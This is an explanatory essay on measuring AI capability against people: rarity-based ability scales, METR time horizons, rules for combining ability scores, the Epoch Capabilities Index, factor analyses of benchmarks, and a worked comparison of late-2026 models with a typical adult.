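Romero and colleagues measure a level of ability by how rare it is among everyone in the world. At level L,

share of people who succeed = 1 ÷ B^L

where B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. Each extra level makes success ten times as rare.

The levels come from ADeLe, an earlier set of 18 scales for rating the demands of a question. The scales include attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and five areas of knowledge. Two less familiar ones are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or online, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person needs to read and complete the task. A language model rates each question on every scale, using written descriptions of the levels.

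ADeLe's designers assumed a base of about 10 for all the scales. Romero and colleagues checked this against questions that people had answered in five existing datasets. For each scale, they kept the questions whose level on that scale was at least as high as on any other, and plotted the estimated difficulty for the world population against the ADeLe level. The slope of the line gives the base.

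| Scale | Estimated base B | Level 3, from the base alone | Level 3, from the whole fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 270 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 15 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 56 |

Level 3 clearly doesn't mean the same thing on every scale, so an AI system at level 3 in both volume and knowledge would not be equally exceptional at both. But the exact figures are shaky, because the formula assumes that everyone succeeds at level 0, whereas the fitted lines start at other values. The last column includes those starting values, which changes the volume figure by a factor of 12 and makes level 3 in spatial reasoning rarer than level 3 in quantitative reasoning.

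These scales are also of little use around the middle of the human range. By either calculation, a question that half the world could answer is below level 1 for both volume and knowledge. Whole-number levels barely separate a slightly weak adult from a slightly strong one, though they can separate a rare expert from an even rarer one.

#### Estimating how the whole world would do

No test has been given to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how the world's population would do. In one case, 19% of 15-year-olds in an international survey had worked out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The researchers gave the model the question, a description of the students and their success rate, and asked what percentage of the world's population would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and mental decline, among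 other things.

Nobody can check these estimates directly, so Romero and colleagues tested the models on a similar but smaller task, predicting a whole sample's success rate from the results of one subgroup, such as women or younger people. The simplest alternative is to use the subgroup's rate unadjusted.

The method worked well on ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests. The five models' predictions were wrong by 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 for the unadjusted rates. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were wrong by 12.1 to 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 for the unadjusted rates. Only two of the five models improved on the unadjusted figure, and only slightly. The adjusted rates also ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately, correlating with the true rates at 0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted ones.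 The comparison is rough because the paper averages the two sets of figures in different ways, but it gives no reason to think the adjustment helped overall.

The method failed on TIMSS more for some countries than for others. Its predictions correlated with the results at about 0.59 in a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, but at about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues see this as evidence that the method weakens predictably with cultural distance. Even if they are right, this is a serious weakness in a scale for the world population, because most people live outside the Western and English-speaking countries.

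The models' estimates also vary in how much the world's population differs from the people who took the tests. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates of worldwide success rates differed from the sample's rates by 17 percentage points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. If half of the sample answers a question correctly, a drop of 17 points means about one person in three worldwide would do so, and a drop of 34 means about one in six.

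Romero and colleagues write in their introduction that, compared with people, current AI is stronger in knowledge than in other abilities. This would support the popular picture of a machine that knows everything but reasons poorly. But the paper has no table of AI levels on the recalibrated scales, and its results are about test questions and human success rates. The claim may be true, but it needs other evidence.

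Rarity also doesn't measure difficulty. Very few people can read Palmyrene, mainly because very few have tried to learn it. A model that can read it has a rare skill, but that skill doesn't necessarily require more intelligence than a common one, such as following a conversation in a noisy room.

### Human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

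Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR arrived at the figure before its latest update. It had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with a program to check the result. Professional software engineers made about four timed attempts at a typical task, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks there were too few successes or no usable times, so METR used an expert's figure instead. It then fitted a curve to each AI's results:

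log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

The log-odds are zero when the chance of success is 50%, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). In an invented example with α = 3, β = 0.5 and time in minutes, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The AI has a 73% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 27% chance of completing one that takes about four hours. It succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take about nine minutes. These are averages, so the AI may succeed every time at one hour-long task and never at another.

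GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks, few of the rest were very long, and the estimates of how long those would take a human were often guesses.

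On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. However, most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

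#### How far to trust the horizon

The trend is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. But METR had left failed human attempts out of its averages, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were too high or too low by the typical difference between people, all the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

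The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR (2026) also warns that getting better at the hardest tasks can lower an AI's 80% horizon, because one slope has to fit both ends of the curve.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor does not make it harder for AI by the same amount at every length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

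Results from other kinds of work are much less impressive. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 came closest on the design task, where every model had been clearly below the required standard a year earlier. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that AI agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

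*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures from inside two AI companies. According to Faisal's account of the analysis, the 80% horizon for real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the METR-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may arise because Naam derived those estimates from a different index of AI ability. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also suggests that models do worse on real work than such estimates imply. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six leading models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

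A horizon therefore applies only to a particular set of tasks. A model can have a horizon of a week on software tasks that can be checked automatically and a few minutes on the mixed requests that come up in an office. Neither figure shows how the model compares with a typical adult, who couldn't do most of METR's tasks in any amount of time. To make that comparison, an evaluator would have to time ordinary adults on ordinary tasks and report a separate horizon for each ability.

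### The objection that capability has no good y-axis

The shape of a graph of AI progress is meaningful only if each unit on the vertical axis represents the same amount of capability at every level. Critics argue that no existing measure of AI capability has this property, an objection that applies to all these conversions.

They argue that a test score is an imperfect measure of whatever the test measures, such as skill at answering mathematics questions, and that this skill is only related to what we care about, such as being good at mathematics. Both relationships can preserve order, so that a higher score usually means more ability, but the same difference in score can reflect a large difference in ability on one part of the scale and a small one on another. Without an independent measure of ability, we can't find out where these distortions are.

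The increase in time horizon from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks enormous when measured in hours but fairly ordinary when measured in doublings. The horizon grew by about seven hours, which is more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. That was 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

Statistical indexes have the same difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, but the size of its units depends on an assumed curve that links ability to the chance of success, and a different curve could fit the data about as well. IQ has a similar problem. Test makers fit its scores to a bell curve, so the step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 115 to 130 by convention. AI benchmarks are further complicated because designers keep writing new questions around what the latest models can almost do.

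The objection is correct about claims of size. It rules out saying that a model is twice as smart as a person, and it means a graph alone can't show whether AI capability is accelerating. It also means that any average of standard scores depends on a choice of units.

Stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the scores on it. A system that scores above the median adult on a sound test of memory will still be above the median after any conversion that preserves order. Its percentile will also stay the same, because percentiles depend only on order.

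Some comparisons between the sizes of gaps also hold on any scale that keeps the order of scores. For example, if a system is better at mathematics than the best mathematicians, its lead over a typical adult must be larger than theirs, because it equals their lead plus the system's lead over them.

Natural units remain useful when they measure what we care about. A clerk who makes half as many mistakes leaves half as many to correct, whether or not she is "twice as capable". Percentiles are still the best basis for comparing a system with a typical person on each ability. When a system outperforms the best person, the evaluator can add the raw result, such as the number of digits it repeated or the share of problems it solved.

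## Combining the scores into one verdict

To reach a single verdict, an evaluator has to combine the scores on the separate abilities, and the rule for combining them can matter more than the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 on ten abilities. As percentages of the maximum, its scores were 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, with the 0 for long-term memory storage.

| Rule | GPT-5's overall score |
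|---|---|
| Plain average | 57% |
| A quarter of the weight each on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 82.5% |
| Half the weight on long-term memory storage | 32% |
| Geometric mean | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% |

In the second and third rows, the remaining abilities share the rest of the weight equally. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so one zero makes the result zero. The minimum is the weakest score.

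Different weights for the ten abilities could make GPT-5 look close to an educated adult or far from one, even with the same measurements. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to "prioritize breadth", and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

### When a strength makes up for a weakness

In a plain average, ten extra points for mathematics cancel out ten lost points for memory. This is realistic when one ability can substitute for another. A model that misremembers dates can still write an accurate account of the Congress of Vienna if it can search for good sources and read them carefully. But it can't look up what a client said last month unless someone saved the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI with a total score of 90% but 0% for long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do.

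The geometric mean is better suited to tasks in which every step has to go right. Suppose a model has to read a number off a chart and then use it in a calculation. If errors in the two steps are independent, a model that reads the chart correctly 40% of the time and calculates correctly 90% of the time gets the right answer 36% of the time. A model that does each step correctly 65% of the time gets the right answer 42% of the time. Both models have an arithmetic mean of 65%, but the second has a higher geometric mean, 65% compared with 60%.

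If the lowest score is the verdict, strengths can't make up for weaknesses. That is sensible for a pilot's licence, since a pilot who navigates well still has to be able to land. But it is a poor measure of progress, because the score can't rise until the weakest ability improves.

The geometric mean and the minimum both give absurd results for some people. A blind mathematician would get zero for visual processing and therefore zero overall, however brilliant she was. These rules measure the absence of serious gaps, which matters in a system that will work unsupervised but is not what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

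### Capping scores at the human level

Hendrycks and colleagues give at most ten points for each ability, so a model that knows a thousand times as much as any human gets the same ten points for knowledge as a person who has mastered everything on the list. Knowledge beyond the human level therefore can't offset any weakness. GPT-5 already had nine of the ten points for knowledge, so even unlimited knowledge would have raised its total only from 57% to 58%.

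A capped total can reach 100% only if every ability is at the maximum, in which case the plain average, the geometric mean and the minimum are all equal. A perfect total shows that a system has reached the human standard in every ability, but not how far ahead of people it may be.

The result of the comparison can also depend on how high the cap is. The invented AI system from earlier scored +4 in general knowledge, +3 in mathematics, −1 in reasoning about new puzzles and −3 in visual perception. The table shows its equally weighted average under different caps on its strengths.

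| Cap on strengths (standard deviations) | Average |
|---|---|
| None | +0.75 |
| 3 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 (the average adult) | −1 |

If scores are capped at the average adult's level, the system gets no credit for exceeding it, so any weakness puts the system behind overall. Since any cap is somewhat arbitrary, the evaluator should choose one before seeing the scores and also report the result without a cap.

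### A score that penalises uneven abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average can make a system look general when it completely lacks an essential ability. His alternative combines a whole range of rules, using a formula called the generalized mean:

M(p) = (average of score^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, M(p) is the plain average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more heavily. As p falls towards minus infinity, M(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence-based score is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1.

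| Model | Plain average | Geometric mean | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |

Fourati's plain average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues report. A single zero score would normally make the geometric mean 0, but here it is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of the maximum score.

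The scores depend heavily on that number. If it were 1% of the maximum instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and its coherence-based score about 36%. The Hendrycks framework is much too rough to distinguish long-term memory storage at 1% of the human level from storage at a millionth of it, so much of GPT-5's coherence-based score depends on a value nobody has measured.

Fourati argues that his score of 24% for GPT-5 is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to the model's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and the zero that lowers GPT-5's score is for long-term memory storage, which the puzzles don't test.

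The stricter rules are more useful for showing which improvement would matter most. If developers raised GPT-5's long-term memory storage from 0 to 30%, its plain average would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54%. Fourati says no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the plain average alongside his score.

### When no weights are needed

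GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so its weighted average is higher under any set of positive weights. Both models scored zero on at least one ability, so they tie on the geometric mean and the minimum.

Some comparisons narrowly miss dominance. Fourati also looked at 17 benchmarks from a Google evaluation report, and Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on all of them. Gemini 3 Pro also beat GPT-5.1 on 16, but scored 76.2% to GPT-5.1's 76.3% on the coding test SWE-Bench Verified. If the other 16 benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, GPT-5.1 comes out ahead only when the coding test gets more than 99% of the total weight, which would be hard to defend as a measure of general ability.

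The coding test was also the only one on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro, by one point. Gemini led by only 0.7 points on a test of using software tools, so Claude comes out narrowly ahead if coding gets 45% of the weight and tool use gets 55%. Someone choosing a coding agent might well use weights like these, so whether a ranking holds under all reasonable weights depends on the purpose of the comparison.

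An evaluator can check a ranking without trying every possible set of weights:

1. Before seeing any scores, write down the lowest and highest share of the total weight that a reasonable person might give each ability.
2. Put the AI and the person on the same scale, apply any cap, and subtract the person's score from the AI's on each ability.
3. If one side is behind on nothing and ahead on something, it dominates, and no weights are needed.
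4. Otherwise, find the worst case for the AI. Give every ability its lowest share, then hand out the remaining weight, starting with the ability on which the AI does worst and never exceeding an ability's highest share. Calculate the weighted average of the differences.
5. Find the best case in the same way, starting with the AI's best ability.
6. If both averages are positive, the AI is ahead. If both are negative, the person is ahead. If one is positive and the other negative, these weights don't settle the ranking.

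This works because moving weight from one ability to another changes the average at a constant rate, so the best and worst cases are always at the limits of the allowed weights.

Suppose each of the invented system's four abilities can get between 15% and 40% of the weight. In the worst case, vision gets 40%, new puzzles 30%, and knowledge and mathematics 15% each, which puts the system 0.45 standard deviations behind the average adult. In the best case, it is 1.9 standard deviations ahead, so whether it ranks above the average adult depends on the weights chosen. If its vision score improves from −3 to −1, it is 0.35 ahead even in the worst case.

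The evaluator should repeat the check with other caps and with scores at both ends of their margins of error. The procedure also assumes that strengths can offset weaknesses. Someone who rejects that assumption will accept that the AI is smarter only if it isn't behind in any area.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). A plain average wouldn't work, because few models have taken all the tests and the older tests are too easy for the newest models. The method resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. If some students took both an easy exam and a hard one, the examiners can use their results to work out how much harder the second was, and then put all the students on one scale.

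Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only the benchmark results. The table compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML is a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

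| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI-1 (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

Each extra point on the index multiplies the ratio of marks gained to marks lost by about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI-1. When the index first came out, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

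In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's scale, 24 points above GPT-5. This score isn't comparable to an IQ of 174, which would suggest genius. An IQ of 100 is the average person's score, whereas Epoch AI fixed its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. If it had given them 30 and 50 instead, the record would be 74 and the gaps between models would be the same. The record shows that Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-5 on these benchmarks, but it can't be used to compare Fable 5.2 with people because no point on the scale stands for human performance.

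### Adding people to the index

In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add human reference points by treating groups of people as models. When it used all 38 benchmarks, average people ranked above experts. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests, on which models had historically done badly, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. The method counts a test as difficult if models do badly on it, so average people got a lot of credit for answering questions that nearly every adult finds easy.

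The lab then removed eight benchmarks whose order of difficulty differed between people and models. After this change, the human groups ranked in a sensible order, with domain experts level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI seemed to have overtaken average people in late 2022. But removing tests that people find easy and models find hard favours AI. The lab also acknowledges that the result applies only to technical and scientific tests.

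In a follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the lab gave every model and human group four abilities instead of one. By the end of August 2026, it found, the best models compared with people as follows:

- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, they were ahead of every human group, including committees of experts.
- On long tasks for AI agents, they were about level with skilled people who were not specialists.
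- On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average people but behind experts.
- On older question-answering tests, people were ahead, but only because nobody had given these tests to the newest models.

The four abilities were much better than a single index at predicting scores that the lab had held back. But the data covered only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks. To get a stable answer, the lab had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. Even then, four of its ten runs put the best models below the average person on abstract puzzles.

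The lab also tested whether strengths make up for weaknesses. Its main version lets a strong ability offset a weak one within each benchmark. A version that required all the abilities at once never converged, and a compromise between the two made worse predictions. These results support averaging as a way to predict benchmark scores, but there is too little data to show that strengths make up for weaknesses in real work.

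### What factor analyses of AI scores find

A single index can work for AI models because those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

Several researchers have used factor analysis, or the related method of principal component analysis, to measure how much of the variation in scores one dimension can explain. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a large earlier study by Ilić and Gignac. More recent analyses include Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026).

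| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% |

Zhu's figure is a share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, and Zhu counts the same model at different reasoning settings separately. In people, the main dimension typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation, according to Krakauer. AI models therefore look more alike than people do in their pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Part of the reason is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 4 to 12 for a similar reason, since both increase with age. Removing the effect of release date lowers Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77%. It lowers Zhu's from 74.5% to about 60%, though the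 uncertainty is so large that the true drop could be zero.

#### What else appears

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second, weaker dimension. Models high on it are good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. This suggests that a developer's priorities affect what its models are good and bad at. The main dimension might reflect one deep ability that improves everything, or it might exist only because developers work on many separate abilities at the same time. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, though Epoch AI notes that the Claude pattern slightly favours the second explanation.

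Krakauer finds that the main dimension explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later figure comes from just four models, so it is weak evidence of a change. After removing the main dimension, he also finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24, and takes this as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. But the calculation would produce an average of about −0.25 whatever the models are like, because removing what five benchmarks share about equally leaves each model with scores that add up to roughly zero.

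Zhu has better evidence that there is more than one dimension. A single index made from the other benchmarks explained an average of 77% of the variation in a benchmark of economically useful work, and three factors explained 81%. The gain is small and disappeared with some prediction methods, but it suggests that a single number leaves out useful information.

#### Why the main dimension doesn't place models among people

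Correlations show which models are ahead of which others, but not how far the models as a group are above or below people. If every model's vision score fell by 30 points, the correlations and the factor analysis would stay the same, even though the models would now be much worse than people at seeing.

Factor analysis finds only abilities on which the test-takers differ, so it would miss one that all models lack, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both lacked long-term memory storage. Missing test results can also hide an ability, as when Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had taken it. A strong main dimension therefore justifies ranking models against each other with one number, but comparing them with people requires human scores on the same abilities.

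### One number or a profile

A single combined score is useful for tracking progress because no one benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend over many years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used the index to show that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The speedup began in April 2024, around the time reasoning models were emerging. Anthropic checks whether new models are above the trend on its own version of the index. According to a company statement quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above the trend, which was within the margin of error.

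Policy thresholds also need something measurable. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Without a single measure of capability, it is hard to tell whether the pace has doubled. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies agree on common limits and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees value in such a shared measure but also drawbacks. One gap is that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns later through reinforcement learning, including much of its skill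 at science and programming.

Neither use requires a comparison with people. A general index can also be the wrong basis for a threshold, because a model with an ordinary overall score might be exceptionally good at designing pathogens. A threshold meant to guard against that risk should apply to the dangerous ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could be misleading and recommend publishing the ten scores with it. Zhu also favours reporting benchmarks separately, because the differences between them help predict other results. A total of 57% could belong to GPT-5 or to a system that scores 57% on everything, which would be worse at mathematics but could remember what its users told it yesterday. The ten scores let readers see that difference and calculate a total using any weights.

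## A worked comparison: the strongest models of late 2026 and a typical adult

This comparison covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, which has versions called Argon, Carbon and Neon. No test has scores for all of them and for a representative sample of adults, so the evidence comes from different tests, models and groups of people. Where the newest version of a model has no score, the comparison uses the score of a close predecessor.

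This comparison excludes physical tasks, such as changing a tyre or carrying a sleeping child upstairs. A language model has no body, so counting them would give people a lead that no improvement in the model's thinking could remove. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) defends the same choice with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech but was no less intelligent because of it.

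Leaving these tasks out limits the conclusion to what someone can do at a computer, which is a small part of many people's day. But the comparison still includes the thinking behind a physical task, such as judging whether a sofa will fit through a door, if a picture is enough to test it.

### Knowledge

Models can be compared with typical adults on academic knowledge even though the available human scores come from experts. Meulendijks lists a score of 94.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA Diamond, against 65–70% for specialists in their own field. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, OpenAI's o3 scored 92.9%, compared with an average of 89.8% for human experts. Most adults know less about these subjects than specialists do, so a model that outscores the specialists also outscores a typical adult. Both models are older than the ones compared here.

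These tests cover only knowledge that people write down for strangers. A typical adult also knows which neighbour has a spare key and when to avoid a particular colleague. A model has this information only if someone provides it.

### Seeing what a scene implies

The models' clearest remaining weakness is in drawing everyday conclusions from pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 tasks about 288 images and 234 silent video clips. Test-takers have to judge, for example, whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why somebody has stopped running after a bus. In another task, they work out the hidden label on a beaker from the labels on the beakers beside it, which go up in equal steps.

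People and models answered in their own words. Claude Opus 5 graded the models' answers against a checklist written by people, and an answer had to meet every point to count. When the researchers had two other companies' models regrade a sample, the graders agreed on more than 95% of the answers.

Twenty people scored 93.1%, while the best of the 25 models in the paper, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Without the pictures, it scored only 6.6%, so it could rarely guess the answer from the question alone. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon is now slightly ahead at 55.4%, but the difference is too small to rank the two models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are not in the leaderboard's top three.

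| What the task requires | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what happened earlier or will happen next | 97.0% | 58.2% | 43.3% |
| Judging space, size and hidden objects | 94.9% | 53.6% | 41.1% |
| Understanding people's motives and roles | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.2% |
| Inferring patterns and consequences | 89.2% | 55.6% | 44.1% |

The human score is probably too high for a typical adult. The twenty people were annotators from a professional data company, and the published counts imply one answer per task, or about 26 from each person. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and reviewers kept only the 15% that passed three rounds of checks, which included unanimous agreement on the answer. This also raised the human score, because it removed questions that people disagree about. For the social tasks, Guo and colleagues warn that agreement within a narrow group of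 annotators does not make an inference universal.

Even so, the typical adult would have to score below about 60% to be level with the best model. That is very unlikely, because the questions need no special training and several reviewers independently found the answers obvious. The reviewers chose tasks that people agreed on, whether or not AI failed them, so the models' low scores are better evidence of a weakness than low scores on a test designed to make AI fail.

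Faulty reasoning explains very little of the gap. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause and attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging an object's size or which way it was facing, 41% to failing to infer something out of sight, and only 5% to faulty reasoning. Letting the models think for longer helped on some kinds of task and hurt on others.

Tools helped more. On a subset of 388 tasks, software that lets a model inspect the images step by step raised Claude Fable 5.1's score from 41.2% to 57.7%, and the best combination, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex, reached 59.3%. The models noticed more clues but made almost as many errors about depth as before (101, down from 102), because zooming in on a flat picture doesn't show how far apart two things are.

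The gap may still close quickly. OpenAI's best result rose by almost 24 points in one generation, from GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.0%.

### Learning from practice

People get better at a game by playing it, but until recently language models hardly did. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) reports results on EBR-bench, in which models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over the ten games, and they improved almost as much as people.

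Other agents have done worse. *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026), a Japanese summary of a study by Yingying Guo and colleagues, describes how 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games. Most shifted from seeking the biggest immediate gain to looking further ahead. On the researchers' measures of this change, 11 of 12 students improved at one game, 10 of 11 at another and 8 of 9 at the third. Four kinds of AI agent designed to improve themselves made brief and patchy gains on the same measures. The agents reflected on their play but could not turn those reflections into lasting changes.

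The two studies used different games and different AI systems, so they don't contradict each other. Based on the newest evidence, the best models are close to people at learning one game over ten attempts, but probably still slightly worse.

No published study seems to compare what people and models learn and remember over weeks. This is a serious omission because such learning makes a new employee useful by the end of the first month. Developers can give a model a file of notes from earlier sessions, but the notes help only if the model wrote down the right things before knowing what it would need. A fair test could have adults and models work in the same simulated office for an hour a day over four weeks, with the same chance to take notes. An evaluator would then ask about events from the first week and present problems that depend on them.

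### Judgment, taste and checking one's own work

Ethan Mollick had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and gave it tasks with no single right answer, which he describes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026).

He asked Fable in one prompt to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two companion apps and learned to change the lights and detect movements of the knob and joystick. It then wrote six games, which worked on the first try.

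Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, says he would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the business could take anyone's money, so it doesn't show whether Fable could run the business. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20–40%.

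The weaknesses were clearest when Mollick asked Fable for a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The finished site covers 35 major works and annotates poems with Auden's own comments on them, and Mollick thinks it would have taken people months. But he called Fable's first version "accurate and joyless", and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. When he asked it to explain the rhythm and word choice of the poems, it wrote confident interpretations without checking what Auden had said. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

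Mollick also asked for original academic research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the result "actually interesting and useful". Downes (2026), in the commentary *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds the demonstrations convincing but could not afford to repeat them.

These examples are impressive, but one person chose the tasks, and nobody gave the same tasks to people. Most adults couldn't have made the website, but many would have noticed that it was boring, since it is much easier to recognise a dull website than to build a good one. But people often miss faults in their own work, so Fable's failure to notice does not show that it is worse than a typical adult at checking its own work. Mollick wonders whether some of the trouble arose because he didn't say what he wanted.

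Good judgment also includes recognising when there isn't enough information. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice such gaps and ask useful questions. GPT-6 Astra scores 65% and Meta's Muse Wonder 80%, but the leaderboard has no human score for comparison.

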